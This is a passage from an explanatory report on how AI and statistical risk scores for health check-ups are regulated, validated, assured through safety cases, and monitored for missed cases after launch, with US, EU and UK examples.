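The FDA made the change without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for a revision of this size. They think the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients.

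Relying on a doctor's review is a particular weakness when the software misses a patient. A doctor can examine the reasons for a recommendation, but the software may make none for a patient it doesn't flag. The FDA recognises that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Even if a doctor looks up a thin patient's low diabetes score, the explanation will show only that weight and age lowered it, not that the training data contained hardly any thin people with diabetes.

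The criteria also take little account of how much harm a missed detection does. A score that estimates cancer risk from routine blood results could escape review as easily as one for diabetes, although a missed cancer may be far worse. The government can bring a type of software back under device rules if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but someone would first have to notice the harm, and the government would have to hold a comment period before issuing the order.

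An FDA review would probably add little for a formula such as PREVENT, which researchers tested widely and published in full. But when only the developer has tested a new machine-learning score, the change may remove the only outside check before sale. The policy treats both the same way if their inputs are ordinary and their developers disclose enough.

### How regulated tools reach the market

A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out the three classes of device. For class I, general rules provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III covers devices for which general rules and special controls would not be enough, and which support life, are substantially important in preventing harm to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk. The Congressional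 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most AI devices so far are in class II.

| Route | When a developer uses it | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo request | The device is new but low or moderate in risk | General or special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
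| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, that it is reasonably safe and effective |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which compares a new product with an existing one. If the existing product finds 80% of cases, a new one that finds 80% may be considered equivalent, even if a clinic would find one miss in five unacceptable. The developer may have to supply clinical data, but normally doesn't have to show that patients do better when doctors use the product.

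Some developers want even fewer reviews. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise disease on scans. A manufacturer with 510(k) clearance for one product in the relevant group could then sell others without submitting a new notification. It would have to follow a plan for monitoring and training, and the existing special controls would still apply.

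When the FDA considers such exemptions, it asks, among other things, whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device or whether the change would not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Missed detections do not fit the first condition well. A radiologist can see when new software marks too many healthy scans, but may not learn for a year or more that it has stopped marking certain tumours.

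A device's official purpose can be narrower than clinics assume. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* describes Viz HCM, class II software that checks electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Doctors are supposed to use it alongside normal care and not to rule out the disease. A clinic that cancelled heart scans for patients the software didn't flag would be using it outside its clearance. Before relying on a negative result from any cleared tool, a clinic should check whether the FDA reviewed the tool for that use.

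### Agreeing changes in advance

A model needs updating as patients and treatments change, but an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Developers can plan for such updates with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the developer follows the plan, it can make those changes without another submission.

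For a diabetes score, a plan might allow yearly recalibration but no new inputs. It could require the developer to give the blood test to a new sample of patients, including those below the score's threshold. The developer would have to keep the old version unless the lower end of the 95% interval for the updated score's sensitivity was at least 75%. If the true sensitivity was about 80%, this check would require roughly 6,150 people, including 246 cases, by the earlier calculation. A plan that tested only flagged patients could approve an update that missed more people.

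The FDA issued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans are also becoming part of how it classifies products. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) classified machine-learning software as class II if it takes measurements from medical images and comes with such a plan. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on plans for medical devices in general among its priorities.

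### A draft that is still a draft

The FDA describes the evidence it wants for AI devices most fully in draft guidance from January 2025. The draft recommends that developers describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two independent, explain how they determined who truly had the disease, and report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for important groups of patients. It also covers how staff will use the output and how the developer will monitor the device after sale. Developers who followed these recommendations would give clinics much of the information they need about missed detections.

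The draft was on the FDA's second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency moved completion of the draft to its top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Developers can follow the draft in the meantime, but it isn't yet settled FDA policy.

The agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, the day after it relaxed the rules for risk scores. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, identifies the document as the final guidance of December 2017 and sees the withdrawal as consistent with the wider relaxation.

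An international group of regulators had written the underlying text, which sets out three questions. For a diabetes score, they are whether the output has an established link with diabetes, whether the software calculates it correctly from the inputs, and whether it identifies people with diabetes among the patients it is meant for. To answer the third, a developer would have to count missed cases. The withdrawal may have little effect, because the FDA's guidance of 29 January still refers readers to the international version. But a developer can no longer cite a dedicated FDA document on what a clinical evaluation should contain.

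### The European Union

EU law is stricter than US law about risk scores. Its definition of a medical device expressly includes software for the prediction or prognosis of disease, and it has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

The Medical Device Regulation classifies software mainly by the harm that the decisions it informs could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a notified body, must assess the manufacturer before the device goes on sale.

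This makes the harm from a missed detection part of the classification, but the resulting class is open to argument. A person with a falsely low heart risk score may die of a heart attack. But the death may come years later, after several other chances to detect the risk, so a developer could argue for a lower class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including its software rule, so developers need to check which version applies to them.

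Every manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. EU guidance for software uses essentially the same three questions as the document the FDA withdrew. The evidence must be proportionate to the risk, and for most software it can come from existing data or a retrospective study instead of a trial.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Developers will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, and check the data for biases that could harm health. They must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, including its accuracy for particular groups where appropriate. They must design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. An old formula with fixed weights may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even though it is a medical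 device.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Until then, the evidence a European clinic can expect for a check-up tool is mainly what device law requires.

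### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates risk software under 2002 rules derived from older EU law. Those rules put much stand-alone software in class I, where the manufacturer registers the product and declares that it complies. Registration alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone outside the company has examined a tool's sensitivity. The MHRA has said since 2022 that it intends to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

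NICE's evidence standards for digital health technologies partly fill the gap. They are advice for the people who buy and assess tools, not conditions for sale. NICE asks for more evidence when a tool has a greater potential effect on care, and it puts software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment in the most demanding tier. For that tier, the developer should have a good-quality study of the claimed benefits, evidence that the tool works in practice in a setting like the NHS, and an agreed plan for measuring changes in performance over time. The developer should also show how it has dealt with bias and health inequalities.

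For check-ups, evidence from clinical practice is the most valuable to ask for, because a model's high sensitivity on old records doesn't show that doctors will order the blood test when it flags a patient. An NHS buyer can require this evidence in a contract even where the MHRA requires only a declaration from the manufacturer.

### What journals and appraisers look for

Doctors usually meet the evidence for a model in a journal article, and two sets of questions help them to judge it. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether they use regression or machine learning. Several items bear directly on missed detections:

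- how the researchers chose the number of patients
- how they defined and measured the disease, and whether this was consistent across groups
- why and how they corrected for class imbalance, if they did, and whether they recalibrated afterwards
- how they chose any threshold
- performance with confidence intervals, including in key groups
- how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs.

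A paper can satisfy the whole checklist and still describe a bad model. For example, Hoang and colleagues were open about the weaknesses of their heart-failure models, but a hospital still couldn't rely on those models.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality of prediction-model studies. It has one set of questions about how researchers developed a model and another about how they evaluated it, and both cover participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The appraiser decides whether the evaluation is likely to be biased and, separately, whether it applies to the intended patients. A study of the Pima women could be free of serious bias and still be of little use to an English clinic. A study in which only flagged patients had the blood test should raise concern about bias, because the researchers didn't determine the outcome in the same way for everyone.

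TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI are voluntary unless a journal or buyer requires them. Most of the resampling papers that Intharah and colleagues read did not assess calibration, so they would not meet the criteria in these tools. A clinic could ask a developer for a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist and have an independent reviewer apply PROBAST+AI. This would take days, while a trial takes years.

### What screening committees require

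Committees that advise on national screening programmes ask for more than device regulators do, because a programme invites people who feel well. Their criteria come from ten principles that James Wilson and Gunner Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. The UK National Screening Committee asks whether the condition is important and well understood, whether the test is safe, precise and validated, and whether there is an agreed cut-off. It also asks for an agreed policy on investigating people who test positive and an effective treatment that works better when it starts early.

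The committee then looks for high-quality randomised trials showing that the screening programme reduces deaths or illness. The benefits must outweigh the harms, including overdiagnosis, false reassurance and unnecessary treatment. A model with 95% sensitivity would not meet these requirements if finding the disease early made no difference, as with the ovarian cancer relapse described earlier.

A clinic that adds a risk score to existing check-ups will seldom face such a committee. The score can arrive as an update to the records software, even though it may determine which of thousands of healthy people get a test. Requiring a mortality trial for every new version of a diabetes score would be excessive, since the blood test is safe and trials of treatment already exist. The committee's other questions take little work to answer. A clinic isn't ready to start using a score if it can't say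 what happens to flagged patients or why the cut-off is set where it is.

### Who answers for a missed case?

Lighter regulation doesn't remove legal responsibility. In *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects liability for malfunctions and misread results to remain a key issue whether or not a product needs FDA review.

The American exemption applies only if a doctor can review the software's advice and make the decision, which also gives the developer an obvious defence when the software misses a patient. Similarly, a label saying that a tool doesn't rule out disease warns doctors against false reassurance but leaves them responsible for patients the tool did not flag. Yet a doctor in a ten-minute appointment is far less likely than the developer to discover that the tool misses a certain kind of patient.

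Doctors may also worry about liability when they overrule a tool. If the software flags a high risk of stroke, the doctor offers no treatment and the patient then has a stroke, a court can see the warning in the record. The safest course for the doctor is therefore to follow every flag, which means acting on more false alarms. A low score protects the doctor less than it appears to, since a doctor who ignores thirst and weight loss because of a low diabetes score may still have been negligent.

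A new EU directive on product liability will put more of the responsibility on developers. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, courts will also be able to presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. A developer that kept no record of its validation would find it hard to answer such a claim.

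### Who asks for which evidence

The table lists the main demands on a tool that estimates disease risk at a check-up. In the table, the FDA's exempt category includes scores under enforcement discretion.

| Evidence | Who requires it | Who recommends it | Who leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in patients not used for training | EU device law, in proportion to risk; the FDA for many reviewed devices | The FDA for exempt tools; NICE; TRIPOD+AI | Nobody, though British class I manufacturers assess themselves |
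| Results by age, sex and ethnic group | EU AI Act from August 2028, where appropriate | The FDA, for both exempt tools and AI devices; TRIPOD+AI | The 510(k) test of equivalence does not demand it by name |
| Calibration | No regulator by name | TRIPOD+AI; PROBAST+AI | The FDA's guidance on exempt tools |
| The same reference test above and below the threshold | No regulator by name | PROBAST+AI, which asks whether researchers determined outcomes alike for everyone | The FDA's guidance on exempt tools |
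| A reason for the threshold | UK screening committee, as an agreed cut-off | TRIPOD+AI | The FDA's guidance on exempt tools |
| Evidence that the tool works in everyday care | NHS buyers, if they write it into the contract | NICE | The 510(k) route, in most cases |
| A randomised trial showing less illness or fewer deaths | UK screening committee, for a new programme | NICE accepts one but doesn't insist on it | The 510(k) route; EU device law for most software |
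| A plan for testing future changes | The FDA, if the developer wants to make significant changes without a new submission | NICE, as a plan for tracking performance | The FDA's guidance on exempt tools |

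## How is the safety argument made, and how are misses noticed after launch?

After a clinic has collected its evidence, someone must decide whether it shows that the tool is safe enough to use. Engineers in nuclear power, the railways and the armed forces make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with compliance, in which a product counts as safe once it meets certain technical standards. In a safety case, the developer has to show that it has found and dealt with the relevant risks.

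A safety case for the diabetes score might have these parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score flags at least 70% of people with undiagnosed diabetes |
| Setting | Check-ups for people aged 40 to 74 in one English region, where a nurse takes the measurements and a doctor can order a blood test whatever the score |
| Argument | Every known way for the score to miss a case has a control, and tests show that the controls work |
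| Evidence | Validation results, a silent run and deliberately difficult test records |

The argument may fail if the setting changes. A pharmacy that used the same score but couldn't order a blood test would need a new safety case.

Sujan and colleagues planned a safety case for software that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of these arrests. The developer had trained the software on Danish, Swedish, and American and Australian English, but some callers would speak Welsh, and few recorded cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh. Good overall accuracy wouldn't show that the software works for Welsh speakers, so the developer would have to supply a separate argument and evidence for them.

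### Starting from what could go wrong

The list of risks comes from a hazard analysis. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a person with undiagnosed diabetes being classed as low risk. A team of clinicians and engineers lists the causes of each hazard, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, chooses controls, and then estimates the remaining risk.

Some methods cover the whole process of care as well as the software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies one of them, system-theoretic process analysis, to a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies. The model is in a silent run. The analysts consider how each decision in the process could be absent, wrong or badly timed. At a check-up, this might reveal that a correct score reaches the doctor after the patient has gone home.

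### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning model. The method has six stages, and if a test fails at one stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

1. **Scope.** The developer describes the system and its setting, and works out which safety requirements the model itself must meet. A cancer-screening model carries less of the burden if a clinician checks every scan independently.
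2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns these into something measurable. "Rarely misses diabetes" might become a minimum sensitivity, overall and in each ethnic group.
3. **Data.** The developer specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure, whose training patients were 93.6% male.
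4. **Model learning.** The developer builds several models, tests them on the internal data and chooses one, recording the reasons for each decision, including the threshold.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers run at least one test for each requirement, using data the developers have never seen. They look for realistic cases that will make the model fail.
6. **Deployment.** The developer tests the model inside the real system, predicts what errors it will make, plans a response to each, and monitors whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold.

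The third stage could mislead the developer of a risk model into balancing the classes, because Hawkins and colleagues ask for a justification whenever one class in the data is much rarer than another. For the diabetes score, the justification is that balancing the classes would inflate every patient's predicted risk.

AMLAS also covers only the model and takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) objects that such methods don't fully address how clinicians and AI work together. In a Danish trial that Sujan and colleagues cite, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who had its help did not do significantly better than those without it.

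### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The model had learned from past records, gaining points when patients survived for 90 days and losing points when they died.

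Clinical experts defined four hazards, each an overdose or underdose. The researchers turned each one into a rule that software could check in the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg.

| Hazard | Rule for an unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors' decisions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean pressure below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
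| Too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 and the maximum dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Fluid withheld from a patient who probably needs it | Mean pressure and central venous pressure both low (55 and 5 or less), and no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres already accumulated, high venous pressure, and the maximum dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The original model made fewer unsafe recommendations than doctors for three of the hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for withheld fluid, the rarest situation. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision.

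Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions out of 984,269 (2.2%). The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929 (1.9%), a modest 12% fewer than the doctors. The four situations arose about 158,000 times at most, so the retrained model still chose the unsafe option in roughly one in eight of them. The researchers compared the retrained model with past doctors, which is a weaker test than requiring it to stay below a maximum acceptable rate of unsafe decisions.

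Some of the "unsafe" decisions may also have been right. Doctors sometimes deliberately keep blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage, and the data probably included dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. The researchers did not assess whether using the model would have improved patients' outcomes, or test it in a hospital. They describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept.

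None of these rates apply to check-ups, but a hazard can be turned into a rule for counting cases there too. For the diabetes score, the rule could be "HbA1c is 48 mmol/mol or higher and the score is below the threshold", since 48 is the usual cut-off for diagnosing diabetes. Software can count these cases once people below the threshold have had the blood test.

### The English safety standards

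England has two safety standards for health software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, including general practices. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must oversee the work. The main documents are a safety case report and a hazard log, which, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, should track each hazard from detection to mitigation and monitoring.

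A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment. Separate assessments are sensible for a risk score because the manufacturer doesn't know how long a clinic's waiting list is or how its staff record weight. A manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 must still meet DCB0129 where it applies.

The current versions date from 2018. A change in July 2025 strengthened the underlying legal duty from "have regard to" such standards to "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England says that organisations still need only have regard to the existing versions, but that future revisions will probably use the stronger powers. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England consulted on revising both standards. In focus groups in 2025, manufacturers and care providers wanted the standards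 to stay mandatory and named AI and monitoring after launch among the gaps.

Many organisations don't follow existing standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 uses of digital products. Among the uses with compliance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had none on record. A product without a safety case may still be safe, but there is no written argument that it is. The survey left out general practice, where many check-ups take place, so compliance there is unknown.

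### Can a safety case become paperwork?

Critics of safety cases worry that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

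A clinic could easily repeat this mistake. The developer writes the first safety case and wants to sell the product, and by the time the clinic writes the second, a manager may have signed the contract. The clinical safety officer can rarely resist. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that NHS organisations have an average of about one full-time equivalent officer each, and that these officers usually have other duties too. The organisations surveyed averaged 83 digital products, so a careful review of each seems unlikely.

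Supporters can reply that a safety case has a more modest aim. Sujan and colleagues suggest that it should make a system's risks explicit, because what counts as "acceptably safe" is usually negotiated. An outsider can then see that a cause of a risk has no control, or that the evidence for a control is weak. This is an advantage over an unwritten judgement, but only if someone independent reads the document and has the power to delay the launch. Agreeing in advance which results would stop the launch also helps, because people who have promised to act on a bad result will find it much harder to explain away.

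### One hazard worked through

The table does this for the hazard "a person with undiagnosed diabetes is classed as low risk". The limits are examples, and a clinic should set its own.

| Cause | Control | Evidence that the control works | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data: the software replaces a missing weight with a normal one | Give no score until staff enter the weight, or order a blood test | 300 test records with facts deleted | Any of these records gets a low-risk result |
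| Old data: diabetes is now more common than in the training data | Recalibrate on local patients | Observed ÷ predicted cases in a new group of 6,150 people who all have the blood test | The 95% interval extends above 1.25 |
| Threshold too high | A panel sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms | Sensitivity in the same 6,150 people | The 95% interval extends below 70% |
| Unseen group: thin adults with the slow autoimmune type | Test anyone with symptoms, or unlike the training patients, whatever the score | Test patients written by clinicians and hidden from the developer | Any of these patients goes without a blood test |
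| Wrong code: the software misreads a diagnosis in the patient's record | Show staff the facts behind the score | Staff enter 300 real records by hand into a separate calculator | Any patient moves across the threshold |

The limit of 70% suits a score that should find 80% of cases. With 6,150 people, the 95% interval would extend about five percentage points either side of the estimate. A score with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass more than nine times in ten, while one with a true sensitivity of 70% would almost never pass. If the limit were 75%, a score with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail about half the time.

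The control for the unseen group is a rule that sends people with symptoms for a blood test, whatever their score. This is more practical than measuring the score's sensitivity for the autoimmune type, because few developers could test enough adults to do that. The rule won't help people who have no symptoms yet, and the hazard log should include this limitation.

Even if every control works, the score will still miss about 80 people in every 10,000. The clinic could remove this hazard by giving everyone the blood test. Haimerl and Reich explain that EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A convincing safety case for the score therefore has to include a reason why testing everyone would be worse, for example that the laboratory couldn't keep up.

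### An error that lasted seven years

After launch, a clinic normally gives the blood test only to flagged patients, so it quickly learns about false alarms but not about misses. A missed patient's diabetes may go undiagnosed for years, perhaps until an optician notices eye damage, and whoever then diagnoses it has little reason to look up the old risk score.

Errors in risk scores can go unnoticed at check-ups for years. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that its SystmOne records system had been matching some diagnosis codes to the wrong inputs for QRISK2, a heart risk formula. An NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, says that scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the facts themselves got the right answer. The formula was correct, so external validation of QRISK2 would not have revealed the fault.

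Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Some patients might have to start statins and others stop. The MHRA said the risk to patients was low. That may be true for most of them, but nobody could easily tell which heart attacks the wrong scores had contributed to.

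### Testing people below the threshold

A clinic can blood-test a random sample of people who score below the threshold, both to help estimate sensitivity before launch and to find misses afterwards. In the 10,000-person example, 1.1% of the 7,280 unflagged people have diabetes, so testing 500 of them should find five or six cases.

The clinic should decide beforehand how many cases would trigger an investigation. If it chose ten, a score working as expected would set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate of missed cases had doubled, the clinic would detect the change about two-thirds of the time. Repeating the sample every year would make the clinic very likely to detect a lasting problem.

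Suppose instead that the clinic tests 300 people and finds no cases. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The clinic can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But a rate of 0.9% would still mean about 66 missed cases among the 7,280 people, so the clinic can't conclude that the score misses nobody. If the rate were the expected 1.1%, 300 tests would find no cases only about 4% of the time, so the clinic should also check that the sample was random and that the people who declined were not the ones most likely to have diabetes.

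A single clinic with 1,000 check-ups a year has only about 728 unflagged patients, so 500 tests would cover most of them. Twenty such clinics could share the 500 tests by testing 25 people each. Even this shared sample would give almost no information about a rare group, so the clinics might test more people from groups they are worried about and give each of those people's results less weight in the overall estimate.

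When a clinic calculates a ten-year heart risk score, no test that day can show who will have a heart attack, so the clinic has to rely on other signals, each of which is incomplete.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the inputs, such as a fall in average recorded weight | Days to weeks | Groups the model has missed since launch, and disease that becomes more common while the inputs stay the same |
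| Fall in the share of patients flagged | Weeks to months | Errors that cancel out, and the wrong people being flagged at the usual rate |
| Random blood tests below the threshold | Months | Problems in rare groups, and conditions with no suitable test |
| Links to disease registries and hospital records | One to several years | Disease nobody has diagnosed, and patients who move out of the area |
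| Incident reports | Unpredictable, sometimes years | Anything nobody notices or connects with the tool |

Monitoring the share of patients flagged would probably not have exposed the QRISK2 error. Some scores were too high and others too low, and 100 affected patients per practice, spread over several years, would hardly have changed that share. Comparing a few automatic scores each month with scores calculated from data that staff had typed in could have exposed the error much sooner.

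### How performance decays

*Validation is not enough* argues that good results before launch are weak evidence of later reliability, because the software depends on working habits and record systems that keep changing. Two hospital studies suggest that predicted risks often become less accurate before the model gets worse at ranking patients by risk.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used real data to simulate several years of use of a model that predicted which children would be admitted to hospital. With weekly retraining, the model's calibration intercept was 0.034, close to the ideal of zero. Without retraining it was 0.321, which on the usual definition means the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted. The average gap between predicted and observed risk also rose from 3.1 to 5.2 percentage points.

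*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found drift in the other direction in a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted links between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. Yet a model built on earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk, partly because the changes offset each other. Its main fault was overestimating deaths in part of the later data.

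Neither study measured a check-up tool in live use, and the first was a simulation, so their figures can't be used to predict how quickly a diabetes score would lose accuracy. But the studies suggest that a stable AUC shouldn't reassure a clinic, because predicted risks can become too low while the ranking of patients stays the same.

### Recalls and incident reports

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and most concerned just two, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect diligent reporting by the manufacturers of these devices,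 so a device with no reports isn't necessarily safer.

The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. About 91% were classed as "malfunction", which suits a broken part better than a model that works as designed but misses more cases in one group than another. In one report, a patient developed serious chest pain after software that analyses the heart's arteries had given a negative result. A person with undiagnosed diabetes may have no such obvious event to report.

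Recalls come later still, because someone has to find the fault and the manufacturer has to act on it. A recall may mean correcting a device rather than removing it from the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

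*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides less conclusive evidence of that link. Among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment for other differences, devices with missing information about such a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be large or nonexistent. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. Combinations of software and hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone, and they can fail in ways that a risk score can't.

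Both recall studies cover only FDA-authorised devices. Many check-up scores in the United States no longer need authorisation, so a fault in one of them may never appear in these figures. A clinic that uses such a score should ask for a contract that requires the developer to tell every customer when any customer finds a fault.
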